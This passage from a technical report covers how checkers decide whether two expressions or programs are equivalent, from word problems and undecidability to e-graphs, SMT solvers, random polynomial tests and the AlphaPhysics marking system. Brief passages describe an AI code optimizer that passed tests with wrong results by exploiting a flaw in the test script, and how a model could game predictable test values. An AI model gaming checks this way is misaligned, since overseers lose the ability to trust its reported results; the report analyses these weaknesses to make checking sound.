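Cancelling the first a on each side leaves law 1426, so every finite magma that satisfies law 477 also satisfies law 1426. Only an infinite magma can satisfy law 477 but not law 1426. *Trace-Tree Magmas* (Zhao, 2026) studies an extreme case, Austin laws, which hold in some infinite magma but in no finite magma with more than one element.

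Janota, Rawson and Schulz report many more cases like this in *Case Study* (2026). They ran Vampire, an automated theorem prover, on the project's questions. It found no finite countermodel for 304 of the false implications, and another program established that no finite countermodel exists for 196 of these. When Vampire runs out of new consequences without finding a proof, the equations it has collected can serve as rewrite rules that describe a countermodel. The researchers could direct all the equations in 261 of the 304 cases, and confluence and termination provers then certified all 261 sets as convergent. The other 43 sets contain equations with no usable direction, and the researchers do not yet know how to certify them automatically.

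Few laws are as convenient as law 477. In the discussion that Zheng started, Amir Livne Bar-on reported a search through the laws with a single variable on one side, which proved 58 of them confluent on their own and found counterexamples for all but 32 of the rest. Completion can make some of the non-confluent laws confluent by adding rules. For example, the rule x ⋄ (x ⋄ y) → x is not confluent, because x ⋄ (x ⋄ (x ⋄ y)) can become either x or x ⋄ x, but adding x ⋄ x → x fixes this.

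It is sometimes possible to prove that two expressions are not equal under the equations without convergent rules. As Roux (2025) pointed out while reviewing the project's Lean code, a calculation is enough if it gives the same result for any two equal expressions but different results for these two. For example, the law x ⋄ y = y ⋄ x only reorders letters, so it never changes how often each letter occurs. Since x ⋄ y contains a y and x does not, the law cannot imply x ⋄ y = x. A checker without confluent rules could use such a calculation to justify some verdicts of "not equivalent".

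### The word problem

Some finite sets of equations have an undecidable word problem, which means that no program can correctly decide, for every pair of expressions, whether the equations make them equal. Miller (2014), in *Turing machines to word problems*, traces this and other limits in algebra back to the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops on a given input.

No program can solve the halting problem. Suppose a program H always gave the right answer. We could then write a program D that reads the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program stops when given its own text. If H's answer is "stops", D runs forever, and otherwise D stops. Given its own text, D stops exactly when H's answer is that it doesn't, so H is wrong about D.

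In 1947 Emil Post and A. A. Markov independently showed that this limit also applies to equations. *Recursive Unsolvability of a Problem of Thue* (Post, 1947) gives a fixed, finite set of equations between strings for which no program can decide whether the equations make any two given strings equal. Post's proof uses a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape.

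1. Write the machine's situation as a string. It lists the symbols on the tape between two end markers, with one extra letter that gives the machine's internal state and position.

2. Turn each instruction into a rule. An instruction affects only the symbols next to the state letter, so it amounts to replacing one short string with another.

3. Add rules that erase the tape once the machine prints a certain symbol. They leave a fixed string F, to which no rule applies. The starting string then leads to F exactly when the machine prints that symbol, and Post had chosen a machine for which no program can predict this.

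4. Show that using the rules backwards adds nothing. The machine never has a choice, so at most one rule applies to any string with one state letter. If a chain goes backwards from C to D and then forwards, the forward step can only return to C, and we can delete both steps. Once we delete all such detours, any backward steps come at the end of the chain. But a chain that ends at F cannot finish with a backward step, because this would need a rule that applies to F. What remains is an ordinary run of the machine.

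Rules that never allow more than one next step are confluent, at least on the strings that matter here. Post's rules fail to decide the word problem because they do not terminate.

Undecidable sets can be small. Nyberg-Brodda (2024), in *G. S. Tseytin’s seven-relation semigroup with undecidable word problem*, presents one that Tseytin published in 1958, with five letters and seven equations:

ac = ca, ad = da, bc = cb, bd = db, eca = ce, edb = de, cca = ccae

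The proof for groups took longer, because every letter has an inverse and cancelling can create equalities that correspond to nothing in the machine's run. Nyberg-Brodda recounts that in the early 1950s B. H. Neumann announced that the word problem is decidable in every group defined by finitely many letters and equations. Alan Turing announced the opposite, and both withdrew their claims. Turing was right. Pyotr Novikov announced a proof in 1952 and published one in 1955, and William Boone and John Britton each gave one in 1958. Post had encouraged Boone to try, according to the obituary *William Werner Boone* (1985).

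This doesn't contradict the ten convergent rules for groups in the previous section. Those rules decide which equations hold in all groups. The word problem becomes undecidable when we add certain equations between particular elements.

### Termination and confluence

People who write rules also lack a general test for termination. In 1978 Gérard Huet and Dallas Lankford proved that no program can decide, for every finite set of rules, whether it terminates. The proof again relies on the fact that rules can imitate a Turing machine. Because termination concerns every starting expression, the proof uses the question of whether a machine stops from every possible situation, which is also undecidable. Max Dauchet later showed that termination is undecidable even for sets with a single rule.

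Confluence is decidable for a finite set of rules that terminates, as the previous section described. Without termination it is undecidable, and Tseytin's seven equations give a short proof. The proof uses each equation in both directions, which makes 14 rules. For any two strings u and v over Tseytin's letters, it then adds a new letter z with the rules z → u and z → v.

If the 16 rules are confluent, u and v must have a common successor, since z leads to both. Neither contains z, so only Tseytin's equations can connect them, which means u and v are equal under those equations. Conversely, suppose u and v are equal. If we replace every z with u in any two strings reached from the same start, the results are equal by Tseytin's equations, so the two-way rules can turn one into the other. The rules are therefore confluent exactly when u = v, and a program that could always decide confluence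 would solve Tseytin's word problem.

Knowing that rules have one property often doesn't make it possible to decide whether they have another. Geser, Middeldorp and colleagues proved in *Relative Undecidability in Term Rewriting* that, among several properties related to termination and confluence, a stronger one can remain undecidable even for rules known to have a weaker one. The termination of equality saturation, a method covered in the next section, is also undecidable in general, as is Lean's built-in equality.

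### When no finite set of rules exists

Completion ran forever on the equation aba = bab in the previous section, but one extra letter is enough to fix this. Let c stand for ab, which turns the equation into ca = bc. Rank longer strings above shorter ones, and order strings of the same length alphabetically from the left, with c above a and b. Completion now stops with four rules:

ab → c, ca → bc, bcb → cc, ccb → acc

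The two sides of the original equation meet, since aba → ca → bc and bab → bc.

Craig Squier proved in 1987 that this kind of repair is not always possible. He found finite sets of equations whose word problem is decidable but which have no finite, convergent set of rules, whatever letters we use. The simplest member of his family, which he settled in later work with Friedrich Otto and Yuji Kobayashi, has five letters. Here 1 is the empty string:

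ab = 1, xa = atx, xt = tx, xb = bx, xy = 1

The first equation gives x = xab. Moving x to the right turns xab into atxb and then atbx, so x = atbx. Adding y at the end of both sides and cancelling xy gives 1 = atb. The same argument then gives attb = 1, atttb = 1 and so on.

If we turn all these equations into rules, the infinite set is convergent. We can still use it to decide the word problem, because a program can easily recognize an a followed by any number of t's and a b. Squier and his colleagues ruled out a finite set by studying how chains between the same two strings can differ. When a convergent set of rules is finite, its finitely many critical pairs account for all such differences, but no finite collection can account for them in this example. An author whose completion run never ends should therefore look for new symbols or a pattern in the rules before concluding that the problem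 is undecidable.

### Formulas and programs

Richardson's theorem, published in 1968, covers formulas in one variable x built from rational numbers, π, log 2, addition, multiplication, sine, the exponential function and absolute values, where functions can be nested. No program can decide, for every such formula, whether it equals zero for all real x. Deciding whether two formulas are equal for all real x is just as hard, since they are equal exactly when their difference is zero.

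The proof starts from equations that involve sums, products and powers of whole numbers. Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson had shown in 1961 that no program can always tell whether such an equation has a solution. Richardson turned each equation into a question about real numbers, using the fact that sin(πx) is zero exactly when x is a whole number. He then combined several variables into one to get a function G that is negative somewhere exactly when the original equation has a solution. The formula |G(x)| − G(x) is zero exactly where G is not negative, so it is zero for all x exactly when the equation has no solution.

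Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953, covers any property that depends only on a program's results, not on how it computes them. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can decide which ones have it. For equivalence, we can show this directly. Given a program P and an input w, we can write a new program that runs P on w, ignores the result and returns 0. P stops on w if and only if this new program is equivalent to one that just returns 0. A perfect equivalence checker would therefore solve the halting problem.

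### What search can confirm

Undecidable questions differ in which answers a long enough search can confirm. One example is the word problem, the question of whether two expressions are equal under a given finite set of equations, which is undecidable for some sets. If the expressions are equal, a program can confirm it by trying all chains of steps that apply the equations, in order of size, until one links the two expressions. If they are not equal, the program may run forever. Where the word problem is undecidable, no other search can always confirm that two expressions are unequal, because running both searches side by side would then decide the problem.

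If two programs always stop but differ on some input, a tester can confirm the difference by trying every input in turn until the programs disagree. No search can confirm every case of agreement. Given a program P and an input w, consider a second program that takes a number n, runs P on w for n steps, and returns 1 if P has stopped by then and 0 otherwise. This second program always stops, and it agrees with "return 0" on every input exactly when P never stops on w. A search that could always confirm agreement could therefore confirm that P never stops on w, which would make the halting problem decidable.

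If the programs may run forever, even a difference can be impossible to confirm. For example, a program that runs P on w and then returns 0 differs from "return 0" only if P never stops on w, and no checker can confirm that in every case.

| Question | Answer that search can always confirm | Answer that search may never confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Are two expressions equal by a finite set of equations? | Equal | Not equal |
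| Do two programs that always stop agree on every input? | They differ | They agree |
| Do two programs agree if either may run forever? | Neither | Both |

As with programs that always stop, any difference between two of Richardson's formulas can be detected. The formulas are continuous, so if two of them differ, they differ at some rational input, and calculating both values there precisely enough will show the difference.

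The Equational Theories Project encountered both patterns. If an implication holds in all magmas, it has a proof that search can find. For finite magmas, search can find a counterexample whenever one exists, but Bolan and colleagues note that no counterpart of Birkhoff's theorem guarantees a proof when the implication is true. As of their December 2025 report, they had not settled whether law 677 implies law 255 in finite magmas.

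### What the theorems leave open

An undecidability theorem rules out a single procedure that is right for every input, but it does not make any particular pair of outputs impossible to judge. For a fixed pair, the answer is either yes or no, so one of two trivial programs, "print yes" and "print no", is correct, and the difficulty is knowing which.

Restricting the language can also make the problem decidable. Polynomials, for example, have normal forms that we can find by multiplying out brackets and collecting like terms. Equivalence is also decidable for programs that always stop and take two 32-bit numbers, although testing all 2⁶⁴ possible inputs would often take too long. The Equational Theories Project settled all of its 22 million questions about whether one law implies another, even though no procedure can decide every such question. The hardest refutation, that law 1729 does not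 imply law 817, took several months and more than 4,000 lines of Lean.

Time limits are a more practical problem. For an undecidable set of equations, no formula can compute from the size of two expressions how long we must search for a proof that they are equal before we can safely call them unequal, because we could then decide the word problem by searching up to that limit. Even short equations can have long proofs. The law x = (y ⋄ x) ⋄ ((x ⋄ z) ⋄ z) implies x = y, so it holds only in magmas with a single element, but every known proof was first found with a computer.

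### Stronger AI provers

An AI prover is itself a program, so these theorems apply to it. More training, more computing power, a larger team of agents or access to a system like Lean doesn't change this. If Lean could prove every true equivalence between programs that always stop, and never proved a false one, we could decide whether two such programs are equivalent by searching for a proof and a counterexample side by side. But that question is undecidable, so if Lean's logic is sound, some equivalent programs have no proof of equivalence in it. A prover could adopt new axioms, but any program that adopts only true ones will still fail to prove some equivalences.

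Better provers can still settle many more of the cases people care about. Janota and colleagues report that Vampire, a conventional prover, leaves fewer than 1,000 of the project's 22 million questions unsolved. An AI system could also find better rules, for instance by suggesting an extra letter such as c in the example above.

The SAIR Mathematics Distillation Challenge, organized by Damek Davis and Terence Tao, tests automated solvers on questions about laws of magmas. *A Certificate-Producing Cascade for Equational Implication* (2026), which describes one of the solvers, explains that an answer of "true" must come with a Lean proof and an answer of "false" with a countermodel. The same program checks both kinds of certificate, and a correct answer earns no credit unless its certificate is accepted.

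## Methods for when no convergent rules exist

An author may fail to find convergent rules because an equation such as x + y = y + x loops when used as a rewrite rule in either direction, because completion never ends, or because no set of equations fully describes the outputs. Different methods suit different obstacles, and some can show only that two outputs are equivalent, or only that they are not.

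### Swapping only when it helps

Ordered rewriting keeps an equation that can't be given a fixed direction, but applies it only where the result ranks lower than the original. This requires a reduction ordering that can compare any two variable-free terms. A lexicographic path ordering can do this if no two symbols have the same rank. If b ranks above a, the checker can use x + y = y + x to rewrite b + a as a + b but not the reverse, so it can't loop.

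Sorting longer sums takes one rule and two such equations:

(x + y) + z → x + (y + z)

x + y = y + x

x + (y + z) = y + (x + z)

For example, they sort (c + a) + b in three steps:

(c + a) + b → c + (a + b) → a + (c + b) → a + (b + c)

The last equation follows from the other two, but the checker still needs it. Without it, b + (a + c) and a + (b + c) would be different normal forms of the same sum.

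Unfailing completion, a version of completion based on ordered rewriting, doesn't fail when it meets an equation that can't be given a direction. It may still run forever. If it stops, the checker can return either "equivalent" or "not equivalent", provided it treats each variable in the outputs as a new constant with its own rank. If it doesn't stop, matches are still reliable, as with basic completion.

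### Ignoring order and brackets

The other way to handle such laws is rewriting modulo associativity and commutativity. The checker treats a sum as an unordered collection, and a rule applies if some of the summands fit its left side. For example, the rule x + (−x) → 0 can then reduce a + (b + (−a)) to 0 + b, which plain rewriting can't do with this rule because a and −a are not next to each other.

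This solves a problem from the section on writing rules, where basic completion failed as soon as the commutative law joined the group equations. If we write the operation as +, five rules are enough:

x + 0 → x

x + (−x) → 0

−0 → 0

−(−x) → x

−(x + y) → (−x) + (−y)

The rules turn −(a + (−b)) into (−a) + b, which is the same as b + (−a) when a sum is treated as an unordered collection of terms. Whoever writes the rules still has to prove that they terminate and test their overlaps, ignoring differences in order. If the rules pass, the checker can return either "equivalent" or "not equivalent" as a definite verdict.

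Matching is the slow step. The pattern x + y fits a sum of n different constants in 2ⁿ − 2 ways, because x can stand for any selection except none or all of them. That is 1,022 for ten constants and more than a million for twenty. If variables repeat in a pattern, even deciding whether the pattern fits at all is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Most rules that people write have short left sides, which keeps the matching time manageable.

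### Keeping every form

A checker that simplifies expressions discards the old form at each step, so without confluence it may discard the one that would have led to a match. Equality saturation keeps old and new forms together in an e-graph, a data structure that Greg Nelson introduced in a 1980 thesis. Each class in an e-graph holds expressions that the program has shown to be equal, and each node is a symbol whose arguments are classes instead of single expressions.

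Suciu, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Semantic foundations of equality saturation*, illustrate this with the equation f(x, x) = g(x, x) and the following expression:

f(t₂, t₂), where t₂ stands for f(t₁, t₁) and t₁ for f(a, a)

The term has 15 symbols when written as a tree, but the e-graph stores each repeated part only once, so it starts with four nodes in four classes.

| Class | Node at the start | Node added | Expressions in the class at the end |
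|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | a | none | 1 |
| C2 | f(C1, C1) | g(C1, C1) | 2 |
| C3 | f(C2, C2) | g(C2, C2) | 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 |
| C4 | f(C3, C3) | g(C3, C3) | 2 × 8 × 8 = 128 |

The program first looks for nodes that match f(x, x), where both arguments of f are the same class. It finds one in each of C2, C3 and C4 and adds the corresponding g to the same class. Another round adds nothing, so the graph is saturated. Its seven nodes represent 2⁷ = 128 expressions, because each of the seven f's in the tree can independently become a g.

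Matching on classes also finds matches that matching on text misses. The two arguments of f(f(a, a), g(a, a)) differ as text, so a plain rewriter can't apply f(x, x) → g(x, x) at the top. In the e-graph both arguments belong to C2, so the rule applies.

When an equation connects two existing classes, the program merges them. Suppose a graph contains p(b) and p(q(a)) in separate classes, and an equation shows that b equals q(a). After the program merges the classes of b and q(a), the two p nodes have the same argument, so it merges their classes too. If the graph is finite, these further merges must eventually stop because each one reduces the number of classes.

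To compare two outputs, the overseer puts both into one graph. As soon as they end up in the same class, they are known to be equal and the program can stop. The program can conclude that they are not equivalent only if the graph has saturated and every equation has been used in both directions. For example, the rules b → a and b → c make a equal to c, but neither rule applies to a or c, so a graph that starts with only a and c would never connect them.

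Suciu and colleagues prove that saturation decides the word problem if it terminates with the rules applied in both directions. If the saturated graph contains an expression, it also contains every expression one step away, in the same class. A chain of steps from the first output therefore stays in that output's class, so if the second output is in another class, no chain connects them. The result requires both sides of each equation to contain the same variables. This excludes x × 0 = 0, because applying it backwards replaces 0 with x × 0 without specifying what x should be.

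### When saturation stops

Saturation can stop where ordinary rewriting runs forever. The rule a → f(a) produces f(a), f(f(a)) and so on without end, but an e-graph represents all these terms with one class, which contains a and an f node whose argument is the class itself. Under the equation aba = bab, each string is equal to only finitely many others, so saturation also stops there, although completion runs forever.

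Other equations make the graph grow forever. With g(x) = g(f(x)), a graph that starts from g(a) gains g(f(a)), then g(f(f(a))), and so on. These terms all belong to one class, but their arguments a, f(a) and f(f(a)) are not equal, so each argument needs its own class.

Whether saturation stops on a given expression is undecidable, but if it does stop, running it will confirm this. It is harder to determine whether saturation stops on *every* starting expression, since no search can always confirm a yes or always confirm a no.

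Suciu and colleagues also give a condition, weak term acyclicity, that guarantees termination from any finite starting graph. It adapts a test from database theory that tracks how rules pass values between positions and where they create new ones. That test rejects rules if a cycle of these connections includes the creation of a new value, since each trip around the cycle might create another. The rule f(f(x, y), z) → g(f(z, x)) satisfies the e-graph version, but it drops y, so a program can't run it backwards, and a saturated graph doesn't justify "not equivalent" for this rule. An author who wants both verdicts has to check the condition on the two-way rules.

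In practice, saturation often runs out of memory first. If we give it associativity and commutativity as ordinary equations, the graph for a sum of ten different constants has 1,023 classes, one for each non-empty subset of the constants, and 57,012 nodes. This is compact, since the graph represents about 17.6 billion ways to order and bracket the sum. With twenty constants, however, it would need about 3.5 billion nodes, whereas ordered rewriting only has to sort twenty items. If a program reaches its limit before the outputs are in the same class, it has to return "unknown".

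### Language models as guides

A language model can direct the search towards useful forms. *Equality Saturation Guided by Large Language Models* (Peng, Ji and Xiong, 2025) presents LGuess, which divides a long search into short phases. In each phase, it runs saturation for up to five seconds, picks a promising expression from the graph as a checkpoint, and starts a new graph from there. It stops when the checkpoint no longer changes.

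The graph usually contains too many expressions to show to a model. LGuess therefore draws one candidate at a time and asks the model whether that candidate makes more progress than the best one so far. It uses the answers to adjust a table of probabilities for which symbol appears in which position, then uses the table to draw the next candidate. It repeats this for ten rounds per phase.

In one example, the task is to simplify (x + y)² in a number system where a + a = 0 for every a. The answer is x² + y², because the two copies of x · y cancel. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, gave the right answer but couldn't produce a valid chain of rewriting steps. With GPT-4o choosing the checkpoints, LGuess got there through these expressions:

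(x + y) · (x + y)

(x · x + y · x) + (x · y + y · y)

(x · x + 0) + y · y

x² + y²

The researchers then tested LGuess on factoring 320 polynomials, with a limit of 150 seconds each. It solved 255, compared with 204 for saturation alone and 3 for GPT-4o writing the whole chain itself. On the 80 hardest tasks, with at least four variables and a degree of at least four, LGuess solved 30 and saturation alone solved 2. GPT-4o's result is probably a poor guide to current models, which are much better at writing proofs that a program can check. The comparison with saturation alone is more informative because it shows that even a weak model can choose useful checkpoints.

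*LLM-Guided Strategy Synthesis for Scalable Equality Saturation* (Yin, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes EggMind, in which, by contrast, a model plans the search in advance. Given a fixed set of rules, the model groups them by purpose and decides when and how often each group runs and when to prune less useful forms to save memory. It writes the plan in a small special-purpose language, tests it on sample cases and revises it. EggMind also extracts short sequences of rule types from the proofs of successful runs and shows the most useful ones to the model. Removing this feature raised the cost of the final programs by 78.3% on average.

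The main test used programs for matrix multiplication and two-dimensional convolution, an operation common in image processing. Compared with unguided saturation, EggMind's plans reduced the estimated running cost of the final programs by 45.1% and peak memory by 69.1%. For one matrix multiplication, memory use fell from 21.6 GB to 0.74 GB. Producing a plan took about 32 minutes and $3.16 of model use, and the plan then worked on other programs of the same kind. On average, general-purpose coding agents that wrote the search scripts directly did no better than unguided saturation. These experiments measured how well the system optimizes programs, so the gains could be larger or smaller for a checker, which has to connect two given programs.

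A bad suggestion from the model can waste time in either system, but it can't make the system treat unequal expressions as equal. LGuess's model only chooses among expressions that the rules have already connected to the starting expression, and EggMind's model only controls when to apply the rules and what to discard. Tests offer less protection against false matches. Peng and colleagues mention an AI code optimizer that sometimes passed its tests with incorrect results by exploiting a memory flaw it had found in the test script.

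The guarantee holds only if the rules, including any that a model proposes, are true and the e-graph program works correctly. Guided search also cannot show that two outputs are not equivalent, because a graph that has lost some forms may fail to connect two equal outputs. The search should therefore return only "equivalent" or "unknown".

### Asking for an input on which the outputs differ

An SMT solver is a program that decides whether logical formulas over numbers, arrays and similar data can be satisfied, or returns "unknown". To compare two outputs, the overseer translates both into formulas and uses the solver to search for an input on which their results differ. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the outputs are equivalent. If it finds one, anyone can confirm the difference by running both outputs on it.

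For example, here are two ways to find the midpoint of two whole numbers x and y, rounding down:

(x + y) / 2

x + (y − x) / 2

The query searches for numbers with 0 ≤ x ≤ y for which the two results differ. No ordinary whole numbers meet this condition. But many programs use 32-bit integers, and in a language such as Java, a sum above 2,147,483,647 wraps around to a negative number. If x and y are both 1,073,741,824, their sum exceeds that limit by one. The first formula then returns −1,073,741,824, while the second correctly returns 1,073,741,824. An overseer whose query used ordinary whole numbers would therefore accept two programs as equivalent even though they behave differently.

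For fixed-size numbers, a solver can represent each bit as a true-or-false variable and turn the arithmetic into a logical circuit. It then tries values for the variables, and when they lead to a contradiction, it records the combination responsible so that it never tries it again. For numbers of unlimited size, the solver uses special procedures, such as those for systems of linear inequalities.

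How much a solver can settle depends on the operations involved. Questions about whole numbers are decidable if the formulas only add variables, compare them and multiply them by constants, but become undecidable if variables can multiply each other. Questions about 32-bit numbers are always decidable in principle, but those with many multiplications can take too long. Loops are also difficult because a formula has a fixed length and a loop may run any number of times. The overseer can write out, say, the first ten passes, but the verdict then covers only inputs that need no more than ten. Covering every input requires an additional proof about what stays true from one pass to the next.

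SMT queries compare values rather than chains of equations, so they can give different results from rewriting. For example, x + y and y + x have different normal forms under the addition rules, but a solver finds no whole numbers for which the sums differ.

The query must also specify which inputs are allowed. The standard input language for SMT solvers lets division by zero take any value, so a solver that compares x/x with 1 will report x = 0 as a difference. If x can't be zero, the overseer should add that as a condition. But each condition removes inputs from the search, and an unjustified one, such as x > 0, can exclude inputs where the outputs differ and cause a false acceptance.

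### Comparing polynomials at random points

Polynomials have normal forms, but these can be too long to write down. Multiplying out (x₁ + 1)(x₂ + 1)…(x₃₀ + 1) gives 2³⁰ terms, more than a billion, but evaluating the product for particular numbers takes only 30 additions and 29 multiplications. A checker can therefore evaluate two polynomials at the same random values and compare the results.

The checker calculates in a finite field, such as the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 for a prime p, keeping only the remainder after dividing by p. By the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, two different polynomials of degree at most d agree at a random point with probability at most d/p. The proof uses their difference, a nonzero polynomial D.

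1. If D has only one variable, it has at most d roots. At most d of the p possible values therefore make it zero.

2. If it has more, pick one variable x and find the highest power xᵏ that appears in D. The factor that multiplies xᵏ is a polynomial in the other variables, of degree at most d − k.

3. Choose the other variables first. Assume that the lemma already holds for polynomials with fewer variables. Then the factor from item 2 becomes zero with a probability of at most (d − k)/p.

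4. If the factor does not become zero, what remains is a polynomial in x of degree k, and a random x makes it zero with a probability of at most k/p. The two probabilities add up to d/p.

The product above has degree 30. With the prime p = 2⁶¹ − 1, the probability of missing a difference is at most about 1 in 77 quadrillion. Repeating the test with fresh values squares this probability.

The size of the field affects how likely the checker is to detect an error. Suppose a model's answer is correct except that it omits the term x₁x₂…x₃₀. If the checker tries only zeros and ones, it will detect the error only when all 30 values are 1, which is one of more than a billion combinations. In the large field, it will miss the error only if at least one value is 0.

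If the values differ, the polynomials certainly differ. If they agree, the verdict is "equivalent" with a known bound on the error, provided three conditions hold:

- The degree must be small compared with p. Squaring x sixty times gives a degree of 2⁶⁰, and the bound is then only about one half.
- The prime must not hide the difference. If a polynomial has whole-number coefficients, the checker sees only their remainders, so it would treat p · x as zero. Choosing the prime at random from a large range makes this unlikely.
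- The values must be unpredictable. If a checker always tests x₁ = 5, a model could add x₁ − 5 to the correct answer and still pass.

The lemma does not apply to logical conditions. Random tests will almost certainly fail to distinguish a program that returns "true" only for a single 128-bit password from one that always returns "false". Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a blog post by Lance Fortnow, contrasts testing whether a polynomial is zero, which is easy with randomness, with deciding whether even a simple circuit of ANDs and ORs can ever return "true", which is NP-complete.

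### Doing without randomness

There is a simple but slow deterministic test for the product above. No variable in it has a power above 1, so its values at all 2³⁰ combinations of zeros and ones determine it completely. Finding a fast deterministic test for all polynomials is a famous open problem. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI separately proved a related result, VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant conjectured in the 1970s.

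The conjecture concerns arithmetic circuits, which compute polynomials by addition and multiplication and can reuse intermediate results. It is equivalent to saying that no polynomial-size circuits compute the permanent, which has the same formula as the determinant of a matrix but with every minus sign changed to a plus. Fortnow reports that, by Anthropic's proof, the permanent of an n × n matrix needs circuits of size at least 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) for some constant c > 0, which eventually exceeds any polynomial in n. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives a slightly weaker bound for OpenAI's proof, with 5/4 in place of 4/3, and notes that Lean has checked the proofs.

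In *Derandomizing Polynomial Identity Tests means proving circuit lower bounds*, Valentine Kabanets and Russell Impagliazzo had already proved that if the permanent needs circuits larger than any polynomial, a deterministic program can test in subexponential time whether an arithmetic formula is zero. (A formula is a circuit that doesn't reuse intermediate results.) The 2026 proofs establish this condition, so such a test exists. It has little practical value for a checker, because subexponential time can still be far too long, and the random test needs only one evaluation of each polynomial.

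Kabanets and Impagliazzo also showed that a polynomial-time deterministic test for all circuits would imply at least one of two difficult statements, one of which was the lower bound for the permanent. This suggested that such a test would be very hard to find. The lower bound has since been proved, so their result no longer suggests this, but the new proofs do not provide the test.

Progress so far has been on restricted types of circuits. *Derandomize PIT one class up*, from a list of open problems last checked in August 2026, reports subexponential deterministic tests for constant-depth circuits and polynomial-time tests for only a few narrower types. *A Note on Deterministic PIT* (Guo, September 2026) removed an assumption from a polynomial-time test for one such type, using an idea that a language model had suggested.

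### Restricting the language of the answer

An overseer who controls the answer format can avoid many of these difficulties by requiring a language in which equivalence is decidable. A program can reject answers that break the format, or prevent the model from producing them by blocking any next word or symbol that the grammar doesn't allow.

| Permitted answers | How to decide equivalence | Main cost |
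|---|---|---|
| Fractions | Reduce both to lowest terms | Very low |
| Polynomials | Multiply out, or compare at random points | Very long expansions, or a tiny risk of error |
| Formulas with true/false variables | Search for values on which they differ | Slow for some large formulas |
| Regular expressions | Build and compare the smallest state machines | The machines can be exponentially larger than the expressions |
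| Programs without loops on 32-bit numbers | Ask an SMT solver for an input on which they differ | Slow with many multiplications |

Regular expressions, which describe patterns in text, show that an exact test doesn't always need rewrite rules. The expressions (ab)\*a and a(ba)\*, where the star means "repeated any number of times", both describe the strings a, aba, ababa and so on. In 1964 V. N. Redko proved that no finite set of equations between regular expressions implies all the true ones, but a program can still decide whether two expressions are equivalent. It turns each expression into a machine that reads a string letter by letter and moves between states, then merges all states that accept the same continuations. Two expressions describe the same strings exactly when the resulting machines are identical apart from the names of their states, so the smallest machine serves as a normal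 form.

The language must still be able to express the correct answer. If only fractions are allowed, a model can't give √2 as an answer, and a checker that marks everything outside the format as wrong will reject some correct answers. Adding features to the language can solve this but may make equivalence undecidable. For instance, context-free grammars can describe correctly nested brackets, which regular expressions can't, but no program can always decide whether two context-free grammars describe the same strings.

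The restricted version should also be the one that people or programs use. If a model writes a plan in ordinary English and then a formal summary for the checker, the summary may be equivalent to an approved plan while the English text is not. This mismatch cannot arise if a program carries out the formal version itself.

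## Checking mathematical answers

Students and language models rarely write answers in a restricted format, so a checker first has to turn their text into mathematical expressions. *The AlphaPhysics Term Rewriting System for Marking Algebraic Expressions in Physics Exams* (Baumgartner and McGinness, 2025) describes a system that uses a language model for this step and rewrite rules to compare the expressions. The checkers that supply rewards for training models on mathematics do a similar job with simpler methods, and researchers have measured their errors on hundreds of thousands of answers.

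### How AlphaPhysics rewrites an answer

AlphaPhysics marks typed answers to physics questions. A language model finds the equations in a student's response and writes them in the notation of SymPy, a computer algebra system. For example, when a student types "m1 x v0 + m2 = m1 x v1 + m2 x v2", the model replaces each letter x with SymPy's multiplication sign. The student forgot to multiply the first m2 by a speed, and the model correctly leaves that mistake in place.

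Four sets of rules then rewrite the student's expression and the one from the answer key. Each set runs until none of its rules applies, and then the next set starts.

- Norm puts the expression into a uniform format. It marks every number so that later rules can calculate with it, turns each quantity a into 1·a¹, and replaces division with a power of −1.
- Canon does most of the algebra. It multiplies out brackets, sorts factors, combines numbers and powers, and applies identities for sine and cosine.
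- Simp sorts the terms of a sum while ignoring the number in front of each, so that terms such as 3ab and 5ab end up side by side and another rule can add them.
- Clean removes the marks and the unnecessary 1s.

If the two final results are identical, the answers count as equal. Otherwise the verdict is "unknown".

The researchers follow the expression 2·b·3·a·5·b + 5 through all four sets. Without the marks on the numbers, it changes as follows:

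| Stage | Expression |
|---|---|
| Start | 2·b·3·a·5·b + 5 |
| After Norm | 2·(1·b¹)·3·(1·a¹)·5·(1·b¹) + 5 |
| Partway through Canon | 5 + 6·5·1·(1·a¹)·(1·b¹)·b¹ |
| After Canon | 5 + 30·a¹·b² |
| After Simp | 5 + 30·a¹·b² |
| After Clean | 5 + 30·a·b² |

Norm makes the expression longer, for example by writing b as b¹, which lets Canon use fewer rules. The rule for adding exponents, xʸ·xᶻ → xʸ⁺ᶻ, turns b¹·b¹ into b² but would not match a plain b·b. Canon sorts factors by ordered rewriting.

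### Termination, except for one rule

The termination proof uses a weighted path ordering, which compares the numerical weights of two expressions first and uses a lexicographic path ordering if the weights don't settle the comparison. Every number has weight 1. If two expressions have weights p and q, their sum has weight p + q + 1 and their product has weight 2pq. Nearly the same calculation as in the section on writing rules shows that multiplying out brackets lowers the weight. Moving the brackets in a sum leaves the weight unchanged, so the path ordering is needed for that step. The researchers used the SMT solver Z3 to prove most of the inequalities between weights and proved the rest by hand.

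Their proof leaves out the rule sin²x → 1 − cos²x. Sine and cosine have the same weight, so if sin²x weighs w, then cos²x also weighs w and the right side weighs 2w + 2. The rule therefore increases the weight in this ordering. It caused no endless rewriting in the experiments, but nobody has proved that it never will.

### Why AlphaPhysics is not confluent

Canon is meant to sort powers by their bases, so that powers of the same quantity end up together and it can combine them. An exponent can break this order. If b ranks above a, powers of b should come after powers of a, but a raised to the power bᵈ ranks above bᵈ because it contains bᵈ. Baumgartner and McGinness expect few such expressions in physics exams.

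A more ordinary failure involves (a + b)/(a + b). When it is written as (a + b)¹·(a + b)⁻¹, two of Canon's rules overlap. Adding the exponents gives (a + b)⁰ and then 1. Dropping the exponent 1 first gives (a + b)·(a + b)⁻¹, which Canon multiplies out into a/(a + b) + b/(a + b). No rule recombines these fractions. If the answer key contains 1 and a student leaves the answer as two fractions, the system can fail to identify the two answers as equal.

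An extra rule could repair this case, but a sum of three terms divided by itself splits into three fractions and would need another rule. For fractions of polynomials, cross-multiplication is simpler. The fractions p/q and r/s are equal exactly when p·s and q·r are the same polynomial, which we can check by comparing their normal forms. This test does not cover formulas with sines, cosines or unknown exponents. The researchers note that any sound set of rules for all their operations must be incomplete, as we would expect from Richardson's theorem.

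### Cancelling x when it may be zero

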